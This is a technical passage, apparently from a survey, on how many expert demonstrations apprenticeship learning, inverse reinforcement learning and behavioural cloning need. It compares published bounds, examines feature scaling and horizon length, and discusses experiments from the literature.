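The formula no longer contains the number of features, but V and B can still grow with it. The grid is a favourable case because only one feature is active at a time. If all 64 features could equal 1 together, and each total could vary independently between 0 and 100, V could reach 64 × 2,500 = 160,000 and B would be 800. The bound would then require about 52,000 demonstrations, while the count based on the ∞-norm would stay at 1,570. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem covers more rewards, since a 2-norm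 of at most 1 permits larger weights than a 1-norm of at most 1.

The table puts the four counts side by side for grids in which one feature is active at a time.

| Bound | k = 64 | k = 640 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng | 100,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Syed and Schapire, with ε′ = ε/3 | 14,100 | 18,300 |
| Worst-case variance (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 1-norm of weights with ∞-norm of error | 1,570 | 2,030 |

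All of these are numbers that suffice. None of them shows that a learner with fewer demonstrations must fail.

### What happened in the experiments

Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations on their 128-by-128 grid from 1 to 100,000 and measured how well the learner did. They gave each of the 64 regions a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random positive weight, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so a typical grid had about six rewarding regions. The expert followed the optimal policy from a random starting cell. Abbeel and Ng averaged the results over 20 such grids.

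The learner approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng also tested three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more data, because it takes many runs before most of the 16,384 cells have an example. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most frequent action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Both did better than cell-by-cell copying when there were few demonstrations, but they never reached the expert's level, because good behaviour in this grid requires different actions in different parts of a region.

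In another version of the experiment, Abbeel and Ng told the learner which regions had a reward, but not how much, and it needed even fewer demonstrations. Both kinds of bound predict an improvement, but of very different sizes. With six features instead of 64, Abbeel and Ng's bound falls from 100,000 demonstrations to about 6,600, while the bound with k only in the logarithm falls from 1,570 to about 1,100. The result is consistent with the direction of both but doesn't distinguish between them, because the learner was already close to the expert with far fewer demonstrations than either bound.

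Two features of the set-up inflate the learner's results. Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the set the algorithm produced, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward or having a person inspect the candidates. The learner also had an exact model of the grid, so it didn't need demonstrations to find out where its moves would lead. The theory also assumes an exact model, so having one doesn't explain the gap between theory and experiment.

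If anything, that gap is larger than it appears from the running numbers. When six regions share a total weight of 1, the largest weight is typically around 0.3, so even an expert that spent all its time in the best region would earn about 30. An error of ε = 10 would then be about a third of the expert's value, which is too large to describe the learner as approaching the expert.

The driving experiments used even less data, with a single two-minute drive for each style, recorded ten times a second. With m = 1 and 15 features, the Hoeffding argument gives a margin of error wider than the whole range of the totals, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The learner's driving still looked right, probably because a two-minute drive on a busy highway contains many separate encounters with traffic, and averaging over these has much of the same effect as averaging over drives. The theorem's bound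 depends only on the number of independent runs, so it doesn't reflect this. However, there was no true reward to score against, so the only evidence that one drive was enough is how closely the learner's lane and collision figures match those of the demonstration.

### Why the bounds are so much larger

One reason is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the most variable totals that fit in the range. Between 0 and 100, the most variable total is 0 in half the runs and 100 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 50. An average region of the grid receives only 100/64 ≈ 1.6 discounted steps per run, and a total with that mean and range can't have a standard deviation above about 12.4. Since the number of demonstrations needed grows roughly with the variance, Hoeffding's inequality overstates it for such a region by a factor of at least about 16. The union bound adds less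 to the overestimate, because treating the 64 possible failures as if they never coincided only raises a logarithm from 3.69 to 7.85.

A second reason is that most errors in the estimate do not reduce the learner's reward. In a typical grid, 58 of the 64 regions have no reward, and misjudging how long the expert spends in them matters only if it leads the learner away from the other six. Errors about those six need not change what the learner does either, since a policy that heads for the right region is still good if the estimate of the expert's time there is somewhat wrong. The proof uses neither fact and assumes that all the reward is on the feature with the largest error.

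Brown and Niekum argue that the main weakness of worst-case bounds is that the reward that does the most damage is often one that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating all allowed rewards as equally plausible and assumes that the expert tends to choose actions that are good for its true reward. It then uses the demonstrations to work out which rewards remain plausible, computes how much the learner would lose under each, and reports a loss that the learner would not exceed under 95% of them.

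A test compared this bound with Syed and Schapire's, rearranged to give a margin of error for a fixed number of demonstrations. The test used 200 random 9-by-9 grids with 8 features and γ = 0.9, and the learner was Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

| Demonstrations | Bayesian bound on the loss | Bound from Syed and Schapire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |
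| 23,146 | not computed | 0.94 |

Every value in these grids lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20, and bounds of 142.6 and 47.5 rule nothing out. Syed and Schapire's bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations. It needs 51 demonstrations to fall below 20, and 23,146 to match the Bayesian method's result after one.

The Bayesian method gets its advantage from extra assumptions, so the comparison is not quite fair. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for any expert and every allowed reward, while Brown and Niekum's requires an expert that is close to optimal and a realistic setting for how close. In this test the demonstrations were perfect, and the true loss stayed within the 95% bound in 98% of the trials. In a separate test the expert took a random action a fifth of the time, and when the setting overstated how close that expert was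 to optimal, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

Brown and Niekum's driving simulation shows the benefit of the extra assumptions. They recorded one demonstration that changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road, and used it to rank three policies. The first avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The worst-case bound, which depends only on the largest mismatch in feature totals, ranked the first policy as the worst, with bounds on the loss of 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11 respectively. The Bayesian bound ranked them correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44.

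The worst-case figures are correct. Even a bad driver spends little time in collisions, while the careful driver's preference for the right lane produces a large mismatch with a demonstrator that used every lane. If the true reward depended only on lanes, the careful driver would do worst. A demonstrator that wanders between lanes and avoids every car is unlikely to have such a reward, but a guarantee that must hold for every w cannot take that into account.

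## How the scaling of features and weights changes the guarantee

A reward is the product w·φ, so multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves the reward unchanged. A bound on the learner's loss therefore needs limits on both the weights and the features, which together fix the units of ε. Without these limits, a designer could bring any loss below 10 by restating the reward in larger units.

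### Four conventions

Abbeel and Ng limit the 1-norm of the weights, but their algorithm searches over weights with a 2-norm of at most 1, a mismatch they mention in a footnote. Later papers often adopt the 2-norm limit. Zahavy and colleagues use it with features between 0 and 1. Syed and Schapire use non-negative weights that sum to 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the 2-norm of both the weights and the features, but they apply the feature limit to a run's total instead of to each step.

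The table compares these conventions for k = 64, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The spread is the difference between a single reward's values in its best and worst states. It matters more than the largest reward, because adding a constant to a reward changes every policy's value equally. A policy can lose at most 100 times the spread, and the last column sets ε to a tenth of that maximum.

| Features | Weights | Largest reward | Widest spread | Demonstrations for ε = 10 | Demonstrations for ε = a tenth of the largest loss |
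| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each in [0, 1] | 1-norm at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 2-norm at most 1 | 2-norm at most 1 | 1 | 2 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Each in [−1, 1] | Non-negative, sum to 1 | 1 | 2 | 6,280 | 1,570 |
| Each in [0, 1] | 2-norm at most 1 | √k = 8 | 8 | 100,000 | 1,570 |

The second row uses the worst-case variance bound from the last section. The third row is four times the first because each feature spans 2 instead of 1. (Syed and Schapire's own figure is 14,100 because of their stricter error allowance.)

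The fourth row is Abbeel and Ng's formula, including the factor k. That factor was unnecessary under their own assumption, but here it extends the guarantee to a larger class of rewards. A weight vector with a 2-norm of 1 can have a 1-norm as large as √k, so accuracy ε for the larger class follows from accuracy ε/√k for the 1-norm class. Substituting ε/√k for ε in the shorter formula gives 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

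The number of demonstrations needed also does grow with the number of features, k. Suppose all 64 features can be active together, and each of the expert's totals is independently 0 or 100 with equal probability. After m demonstrations, each estimated total is typically off by 50/√m, and the whole vector by 8 × 50/√m. If the learner reproduces the estimate exactly, and the reward weights have a 2-norm of 1 and point along the error, the loss equals the length of the error vector. Reducing the loss to 10 then takes about 1,600 demonstrations with 64 features but only 25 with one feature. If the weights instead have a 1-norm of 1, the loss is at most the largest single error, and about 170 demonstrations are enough for 64 features.

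The last column shows that the conventions differ mostly in what an error of 10 means. With 2-norm weights, values can reach 800, so limiting the error to 10 is much stricter than when values can reach only 100. This makes some comparisons in the literature hard to interpret. For example, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts an error bound that grows linearly with k, for reward functions with bounded features, with one that grows logarithmically, for maximum-entropy methods. These methods match the expert's totals while acting as randomly as possible. But ordinary feature matching also has a logarithmic dependence on k if the weights obey a 1-norm limit.

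### Rescaling by 1−γ

Many papers multiply feature expectations by 1−γ. Abbeel and Ng do this in their plot of convergence speed, where a distance of 0.04 represents 4 discounted steps. Syed and Schapire do it in their algorithm. If features lie in [−1, 1], the learner's feature expectation minus the expert's lies between −2 and 2 after both are multiplied by 1−γ. They then add 2 and divide by 4 because their game-playing method needs numbers between 0 and 1.

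This rescaling doesn't change any guarantee as long as ε is rescaled too. The number of demonstrations depends on the product ε(1−γ), where ε is on the original scale. In the running example this product is 0.1, so ε = 10 on the original scale becomes ε = 0.1 on the new one. Putting ε = 0.1 into the formula for unscaled totals by mistake gives 15.7 million demonstrations instead of 1,570.

### Changing the units of one feature

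If only one feature is multiplied by c and the limit on the weights stays the same, a weight of 1 on the scaled feature equals a weight of c on the original. The guarantee therefore covers rewards that put more weight on this feature when c is above 1, and fewer rewards when c is below 1. A learner that matches the scaled total to within ε matches the original total to within ε/c, so the tolerance on the original total shrinks as c grows.

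For example, a car may have two features, its speed and a collision indicator. Speeds range from 0 to 50 metres per second, and the expert drives at a steady 25 and never collides. The true reward is 0.01 for each metre per second, minus 0.5 during a collision. The designer can record speed in metres or kilometres per second, and in both cases the learner matches each feature's total to within 10.

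| | Metres per second | Kilometres per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's discounted speed total | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| Permitted error in average speed | 0.1 m/s | 100 m/s |
| True weight on speed (the limit is 1) | 0.01 | 10 |
| Demonstrations to estimate the speed total to within 5 | 2.2 million | none |

When speed is measured in kilometres per second, a parked car passes the test because its speed total of 0 is within 10 of 2.5 and it never collides. Under the true reward, it loses 0.01 × 2,500 = 25. The theorem still holds, because the true weight on speed is now 10, which is outside the allowed class. The guarantee covers only rewards for which the difference between 25 metres per second and a standstill is worth at most 2.5 over the whole run.

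Measuring speed in metres per second solves this problem but makes the accuracy requirement unreasonably strict. The guarantee then covers rewards that give 1 for each metre per second. These can produce values of 5,000, so an ε of 10 requires an accuracy of 0.2%.

The obvious remedy is to divide speed by its maximum, so that both features lie between 0 and 1. The true weights become 0.5 and −0.5, the learner has to match the average speed to within 5 metres per second, and about 880 demonstrations suffice for both features. But the tolerance for collisions is still 10 discounted steps out of 100, which few people would accept in a car. Multiplying the collision indicator by 10 cuts the tolerance to one step and raises the Hoeffding count a hundredfold, to about 88,000. (A variance-based bound would require fewer if the expert rarely collides.) The scaling determines how accurately the learner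 has to match each feature, even if the designer hasn't considered this.

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2007) argue that Abbeel and Ng's method has a major hidden assumption, which is that the scaling of the features is known. In their example, two features have equal weights of about 0.71, and the learner matches the expert on the second feature but falls short by ε on the first. If the expert's feature totals are (0, 50) and the learner's are (−10, 50), the learner earns 80% of what the expert earns. If the first feature is actually 100 times larger than the designer assumed, the learner's total for it is −1,000. The expert still earns 35, but the learner earns −672. A larger factor can make the ratio arbitrarily bad.

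This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's theorem, because Neu and Szepesvári keep the weights fixed while the feature grows, which changes the reward itself. In the designer's units, the reward has a weight of 71. Abbeel and Ng state their limit on the weights, but Neu and Szepesvári are right that the designer cannot check it, since the weights are unknown.

Giving each feature its own tolerance makes the bound independent of the features' units. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses Hoeffding's inequality to set a tolerance εᵢ proportional to the range of feature i, and bounds the performance gap by the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|. Multiplying a feature by c multiplies its tolerance by c and divides its weight by c, so the bound stays the same. With 880 demonstrations, the tolerances in the car example are 5 for collisions and 250 for speed in metres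 per second, or 0.25 in kilometres per second. The weighted sum is 5 with either unit of speed. Error in the demonstrations' average can add up to another 5, so the safe figure is 10. However, the bound contains the unknown weights, so calculating a number from it still requires assuming a limit on them.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour achieve something similar for errors in the learned weights. They measure these errors in a norm weighted by the curvature of the training loss. When a feature grows by a factor of c, the squared error in its weight shrinks by a factor of c² and the curvature grows by the same factor, so their product doesn't change. Their limit on the length of the weight vector still depends on the features' units.

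### Duplicated and correlated features

Listing a feature twice effectively rescales it, but only under some norms. With a 1-norm limit on the weights, the weights on the copies can't add up to more than 1, so the class of rewards stays the same, as does the largest error in any feature's total. With a 2-norm limit, n copies can each have a weight of 1/√n, which adds up to √n on the underlying feature. The 2-norm distance between learner and expert also counts the same mismatch n times. Four copies of the collision indicator therefore have the same effect as multiplying it by 2, which halves the tolerance for collisions from 10 steps to 5.

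A designer is much more likely to include several features that nearly repeat one another, such as sensors that all respond to the nearest car, than to list the same feature four times. Under the 2-norm, these near-duplicates push the learner to match what they have in common, at the expense of features that appear once.

Correlation causes a different problem when the reward depends on the small difference between two features. Suppose one feature is the car's own speed and another is the speed of the car ahead, both divided by 50 metres per second. The driver mostly cares about closing speed, which in this traffic lies between 0 and 5 metres per second, and the reward falls from 0 to −1 over that range. This reward has weights of −10 and 10 on the two features, so the 1-norm is 20. Matching both feature totals to within 10 then limits the loss only to 200, which is a useless guarantee because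 no policy could lose more than 100. This happens even though the reward is exactly linear in the features and the representation error is therefore zero. If closing speed is added as a third feature, divided by its maximum of 5, the reward needs only a weight of −1 on that feature, and matching its total to within 10 limits the loss to 10.

### Features with an unknown sign

If a designer doesn't know which features are good and which are bad, Syed and Schapire suggest listing every feature and its negative, plus a feature that always equals 0. The reward 0.3f₁ − 0.5f₂ then has weights of 0.3 on f₁, 0.5 on −f₂ and the remaining 0.2 on the zero feature, so that the weights sum to 1. Every reward in Abbeel and Ng's class can be written this way, so the representation error cannot rise.

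The device requires few extra demonstrations. It increases the number of features from 64 to 129, which raises Syed and Schapire's count from 14,100 demonstrations to 15,400. Even that increase is avoidable, because the estimate for −f is wrong exactly when the estimate for f is. If the original features lie between 0 and 1, each feature in the longer list still has a range of width 1, so the fourfold increase in demonstrations for the range [−1, 1] does not apply either.

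Including both f and −f for even one feature reduces v*, the guaranteed improvement over the expert, to zero, because any gain on f is an equal loss on −f. A designer who does this for one lane indicator also loses the guaranteed improvement on collisions and speed, although the learner may still improve on them in practice.

Even when all the signs are known, the size of the features affects which policy the learner chooses. In the earlier example, the learner chose gains of (10, 5) over gains of (30, 1) because its smallest gain was larger. If the designer divides the first feature by 30, the gains become (0.33, 5) and (1, 1), and the learner chooses the second policy. In Syed and Schapire's driving test, each of the three features spans exactly 1/2, so the algorithm treats the difference between the slowest and the fastest speed as equal to the difference between colliding and not colliding.

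### Experiments

Neu and Szepesvári tested the effect of scaling on 10-by-10 grids, with five randomly constructed features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. They multiplied the feature vector by a random 5-by-5 matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The true reward is still exactly linear in the new features, so a method unaffected by scaling should do equally well. Since each new feature is a positively weighted sum of the same five features, the test introduces correlation as well as rescaling.

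"Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods" compares Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with three versions of its own method, which adjusts the reward weights step by step until the resulting near-optimal policy chooses the expert's actions. One version uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy, so the units of the weights don't matter. Another uses RPROP, which adapts the step sizes. The score is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, counting states more if the expert visits them often.

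| Method | Original features: mean (deviation) | Transformed features: mean (deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) |
| Plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) |
| Max-margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) |

These numbers only weakly support Neu and Szepesvári's conclusion that the max-margin algorithm suffers badly. Its mean error rises by about half, but on the original features the deviation was already three times the mean. The effect is clearer for plain gradients, which the transformation mainly slowed down. The score is also a poor fit for the question here, because feature matching doesn't try to copy the expert's actions.

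Their second test is a sailing problem in which a boat has to reach its destination as fast as possible. The reward's six weights are −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3. The weight of −100,000 in effect forbids sailing into the wind. After rescaling to a 1-norm of 1, the absolute values of the other five weights add up to 0.00013. In a task with features between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of 100, those five together could change the value by at most 0.013. A guarantee with ε = 10 would then not constrain how fast the boat arrives. On a 4-by-4 lake, natural gradients reproduced the expert's choices in more states than the max-margin algorithm did, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

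In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Neu and Szepesvári applied several of these algorithms to parsing newspaper sentences. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and Syed and Schapire's algorithm performed about equally well, but both did significantly worse than a maximum-entropy method and Neu and Szepesvári's own method. The sensitivity tests varied step sizes and regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) but not the scale of the features, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from feature scale.

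## How the number grows with the length of the task

The counts based on Hoeffding's inequality all contain the factor 1/(1−γ)², because a feature's total over a run can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so if the totals span a range ten times as wide, the learner needs a hundred times as many runs for the same absolute error.

### A fixed error or a fixed fraction

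Whether longer tasks need more demonstrations depends on how ε changes with task length. The table uses the shorter formula for the count, 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ), with k = 64 and δ = 0.05.

| γ | Maximum value | Demonstrations for ε = 1 | Demonstrations for ε = 10% of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 157,000 | 1,570 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 15.7 million | 1,570 |

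An error of 1 is a tenth of the maximum value when γ = 0.9 but only a thousandth when γ = 0.999. In the third column, therefore, the standard gets stricter as the task gets longer, and the stricter standard accounts for all of the growth.

Recording a task more often adds time steps without changing the task itself. Suppose a designer records a car once a second with γ = 0.99, and then switches to ten recordings a second. To discount the future at the same rate per second, γ has to rise to about 0.999, which makes every value about ten times larger. Keeping ε = 10 would then raise the count about a hundredfold. Instead, ε should grow in proportion to the values, which keeps the count the same.

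A fixed ε makes more sense when people count individual mistakes. For example, the owner of a delivery robot may accept one extra step of contact with pedestrians per trip, however long the trip is. On longer trips, this standard requires a lower rate of contact, and measuring a lower rate to the same relative accuracy takes more data.

The quadratic growth for fixed ε is also a worst case. Suppose a feature equals 1 half the time. If an expert sets the feature by a coin flip at the start of each run and keeps it there, the total for γ = 0.99 is either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50. If the expert flips the coin again at every step, the ups and downs within a run mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is only 3.5. For γ = 0.999, the standard deviations are 500 and 11.2. The variance grows a hundredfold for the first expert but only tenfold for the second, so the second needs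 ten times as many demonstrations as before for the same ε, and a tenth as many as before if the error is held to the same fraction of the maximum total. Real experts fall between these two, but the theorem's bound must hold for the first as well.

### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

Many tasks end after a set number of steps, H, and don't need discounting. The feature totals then lie between 0 and H, and the same proof gives

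m ≥ 2(H/ε)² · ln(2k/δ).

For H = 100 and ε = 10 this is again 1,570. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, including their own from 2023, typically depend quadratically on the horizon. Their variance-based bound is also quadratic in the worst case. If the feature vector has length at most 1 at each step, the total over a run has length at most H, and its variance can reach H².

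The count depends on the range of the totals, which can be small even when the task is long. In a board game, a single feature might equal 1 on the last move if the player has won and 0 otherwise. Its total is 0 or 1 whether the game lasts 20 moves or 200. If all the features are of this kind, the count is 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε², where ε is now measured as a probability of winning. Coming within ten percentage points of the expert's winning rate takes at most 1,570 games, whatever their length.

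### Cutting recordings short

A discounted run goes on for ever, but a recording has to stop. If it stops after H steps, it misses at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ)

of any feature's total. Abbeel and Ng set this remainder equal to the error they are willing to accept and solve for H. Syed and Schapire use a slightly longer recording,

H ≥ (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε_H(1−γ))),

where ε_H is the accepted error. For γ = 0.99 and ε_H = 10, both formulas give about 230 steps, and each tenfold cut in ε_H adds roughly another 230.

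An ε_H of 10 would use up the whole error allowance in the running example, so in practice it has to be smaller. In Syed and Schapire's theorem it counts twice, just as the sampling error does. If there are no other errors, the ε′ in their formula is at most (ε − 2ε_H)/3. Shorter recordings therefore require more of them:

| ε_H | Steps per demonstration | Demonstrations for ε = 10 | Total steps |
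| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 351 | 88,300 | 31 million |
| 1 | 461 | 22,100 | 10.2 million |
| 0.3 | 581 | 16,000 | 9.3 million |
| 0.1 | 691 | 14,700 | 10.2 million |

The total hardly changes between ε_H = 1 and ε_H = 0.1. If each run is hard to set up, the longer recordings are better.

Stopping at random avoids the truncation error. After each step, the person recording ends the run with probability 1−γ, and then keeps only the features of the last state. The run ends at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, which is the discount weight of that step times 1−γ, so dividing the recorded features by 1−γ gives an estimate that equals μ_E on average. Each estimate lies between 0 and 100, so Hoeffding's inequality again gives 1,570 runs, averaging only 100 steps each. Because this method uses only the last state of each run, averaging whole runs is much more efficient for an expert whose totals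 barely vary from run to run.

### Average reward

Discounting poorly suits a lift or a warehouse that runs for years, where a reward next month matters as much as one today. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, replace the discounted total with the long-run average reward per step. They assume that under any policy the system can get from every state to every other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. The share of time it spends in each state then settles to a fixed value, whatever the starting state, and these shares form the policy's stationary distribution. The average reward is the dot product of w and the features' averages under this distribution.

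Those averages lie between 0 and 1, so 1/(1−γ) disappears from the count. The short proof requires

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε²

independent states drawn from the expert's stationary distribution. With ε = 0.1 per step, that is 1,570 states. The theorem in Zahavy and colleagues has 18 in place of 2, because it follows Syed and Schapire in leaving only a third of ε for sampling error, and gives 14,100.

Without discounting, each sample is a single state instead of a whole run, but the learner must draw that state from the stationary distribution, which can itself take a very long run. Zahavy and colleagues say that with discounting, one unbiased estimate requires a complete run, although random stopping avoids this requirement.

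How long to wait before sampling depends on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the system has nearly forgotten where it started. Zahavy and colleagues give an example with two states. The right state always leads to the left one, and the left state leads to either with equal probability. In the long run the chain spends two thirds of its time on the left. If it starts on the right, however, its probability of being on the left is 0.5 after two steps and 0.625 after four steps, the mixing time by their definition. Sampling at either point gives a biased estimate, however many samples are taken. Waiting 30 steps makes the bias negligible but wastes most of the steps. When the mixing time is unknown, nobody can tell whether they are sampling too early or waiting too long, and estimating the mixing time itself takes a lot of data.

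Their solution uses coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson developed in the 1990s. The method starts a separate simulation in every state at some moment in the past. Whenever two simulations reach the same state, they continue as one. If all have merged by the present, the present state can't depend on the starting state, and it is an exact draw from the stationary distribution. If they haven't merged, the method starts from further back and reuses the random moves it has already drawn for the later steps.

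This method requires no knowledge of the mixing time, but the expected number of steps per sample grows like the number of states times the mixing time. A grid with 16,384 cells would need on the order of 16,384 mixing times for each of the 1,570 samples. The expert would also have to say what it would do in any state the simulations reach, which Zahavy and colleagues concede may be tedious. They offer an alternative that needs two expert runs per round, both starting from the same state, with the learner choosing the first action in one of them. The difference in feature totals, added up until the runs meet, is an unbiased estimate of the difference between learner and expert. This estimate can vary a great deal, though, and in the worst case the number of rounds again depends on the mixing time.

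An alternative is to estimate the expert's policy and calculate its stationary distribution, but Zahavy and colleagues warn that an error of ε in the policy can become an error on the order of ε times the mixing time in the distribution. Suppose a driver in the right lane moves to the left lane with probability 0.001 at each step, and moves back with the same probability. The driver spends half the time in each lane. A learner that leaves the right lane with probability 0.002, but returns with the same probability as the driver, is off by only 0.001 in its policy but spends just a third of its time in the right lane.

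### How errors build up in behavioural cloning

The lane example shows how small errors in copied actions can compound, which is the main weakness of behavioural cloning. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the argument. Suppose that in states the expert visits, the learner picks a wrong action with probability p. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability p(1−p)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and loses all the remaining reward, which is H − t + 1 in a task of H steps. Summed over all steps, the expected loss is about pH²/2 when pH is small. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.5 in a task of 100 steps and 48 in a task of 1,000. If p is instead an average over the run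 and the mistakes all happen at the first step, the loss can reach pH².

This calculation assumes that the learner never recovers. A car that drifts slightly and then steers back loses very little, so the quadratic bound can be far too pessimistic.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to train over several rounds, gradually handing control from the expert to the learner. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives a method that also collects the expert's advice in states the learner reaches, and the number of mistakes then grows linearly with the length of the task. Both methods need the expert to be available during training. Access to the expert does not always help, however. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs tasks in which a learner that can question the expert does no better than behavioural cloning.

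### Cloning without the extra factor

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that behavioural cloning can avoid the quadratic growth. A simple case shows the main idea. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner has a list of N candidate policies that includes the expert's. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with every action in the m demonstrations.

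Consider a candidate that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a run with probability q. It survives m demonstrations with probability (1−q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm). By the union bound, with probability at least 1−δ, every surviving candidate has q ≤ ln(N/δ)/m. Until the first disagreement, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. It can therefore lose at most H, and only in a fraction q of runs:

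gap ≤ H · ln(N/δ)/m.

The older analysis loses a factor of H because it uses only p, the average rate of mistakes per step. At that rate, up to a fraction pH of the runs could contain a mistake, so the bound has to allow for that many. But the demonstrations are whole runs, so they directly limit the fraction of runs that contain a mistake.

The table compares the counts for ε = 1, with a million candidate policies for cloning and 64 features for matching.

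| Steps H | Feature matching | Cloning, older analysis | Cloning, whole runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,570 | 1,680 | 170 |
| 100 | 157,000 | 168,000 | 1,680 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 million | 16.8 million | 16,800 |

If ε is a tenth of the maximum value, the last column stays at 170 and the matching column at 1,570 as H increases, while the count from the older analysis still grows in proportion to H. Halving ε doubles the whole-run count but quadruples the count for matching.

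Foster and colleagues' theorem also covers stochastic experts. The learner minimises the log-loss, so it picks the policy that gives the highest probability to the actions in the demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, a deterministic candidate that disagrees with the demonstrations even once gives them probability zero, so this rule reduces to the one above.

The theorem measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, D², between the learner's runs and the expert's. For each possible run, it takes the square roots of the two probabilities and squares their difference, and then adds up the results. D² is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the learner never produces a run that the expert could produce. In the deterministic case it equals 2q. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that D² falls in proportion to 1/m when the policy class contains the expert's policy and is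 not too large. They also give the inequality that converts this distance into a performance gap. If a run's total reward lies between 0 and B, then, up to constants and a logarithm,

gap ≲ √(V_act × D²) + B × D².

V_act is the expected sum of the squared advantages of the expert's actions over a run. An action's advantage is how much more it is worth than the expert's average from that state. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so that action's worth equals the average and every advantage is zero. Only the second term then remains, and the gap shrinks like 1/m.

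If the expert acts at random, the gap can shrink more slowly. Suppose it chooses with equal probability between routes worth 60 and 40. The advantages are 10 and −10, so V_act = 100. A learner that takes the better route with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5 loses 0.05 × 20 = 1, and D² is about 0.0025. Halving the loss requires halving the error in this probability, which cuts D² to a quarter and takes about four times as many demonstrations.

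V_act never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward, and it can be much smaller, because it leaves out the randomness of the environment. In the grid, 30% of moves don't go as intended, so even a deterministic expert's feature totals vary from run to run. Feature matching has to average out this variation, but cloning doesn't, because it uses only the expert's action in each cell.

Meeting the conditions on the policy class can require many demonstrations, however. Suppose the expert in the grid follows a rule with one action per cell. There are 4^16,384 such rules, so in a version of the task with a fixed number of steps, the simple bound requires 227,000 demonstrations to keep the loss within a tenth of the maximum. With one action per region, there are only 4^64 rules and the formula gives about 920 demonstrations, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the expert's rule is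 not among them. Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment showed both problems. The class also grows if the expert may use a different rule at each step. N rules per step make N^H policies, which adds a factor of H to the logarithm, so the number of demonstrations again grows quadratically with H for fixed ε.

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy, for example because a robot has different sensors from the person demonstrating the task. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it must interact with the environment to learn which ones greatly reduce its performance.

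### When actions are continuous

The argument about whole runs works only if the learner chooses exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is reasonable for moves on a grid but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the expert's action depends on one number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number. From n noiseless examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right action, but the probability that it chooses a wrong one is still 1. The fraction of runs with a mistake is then also 1, so the bounds above give no guarantee.

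A learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even in systems where small disturbances die out. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which, after a small push, the state returns towards its original course exponentially fast, both when left alone and when the expert is in control. They construct tasks of H steps in which the learner's error when it is in control is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the smallest achievable error on the expert's own states, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200 steps. If the error on the expert's states falls like 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations, then below the ceiling every 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed for the same error.

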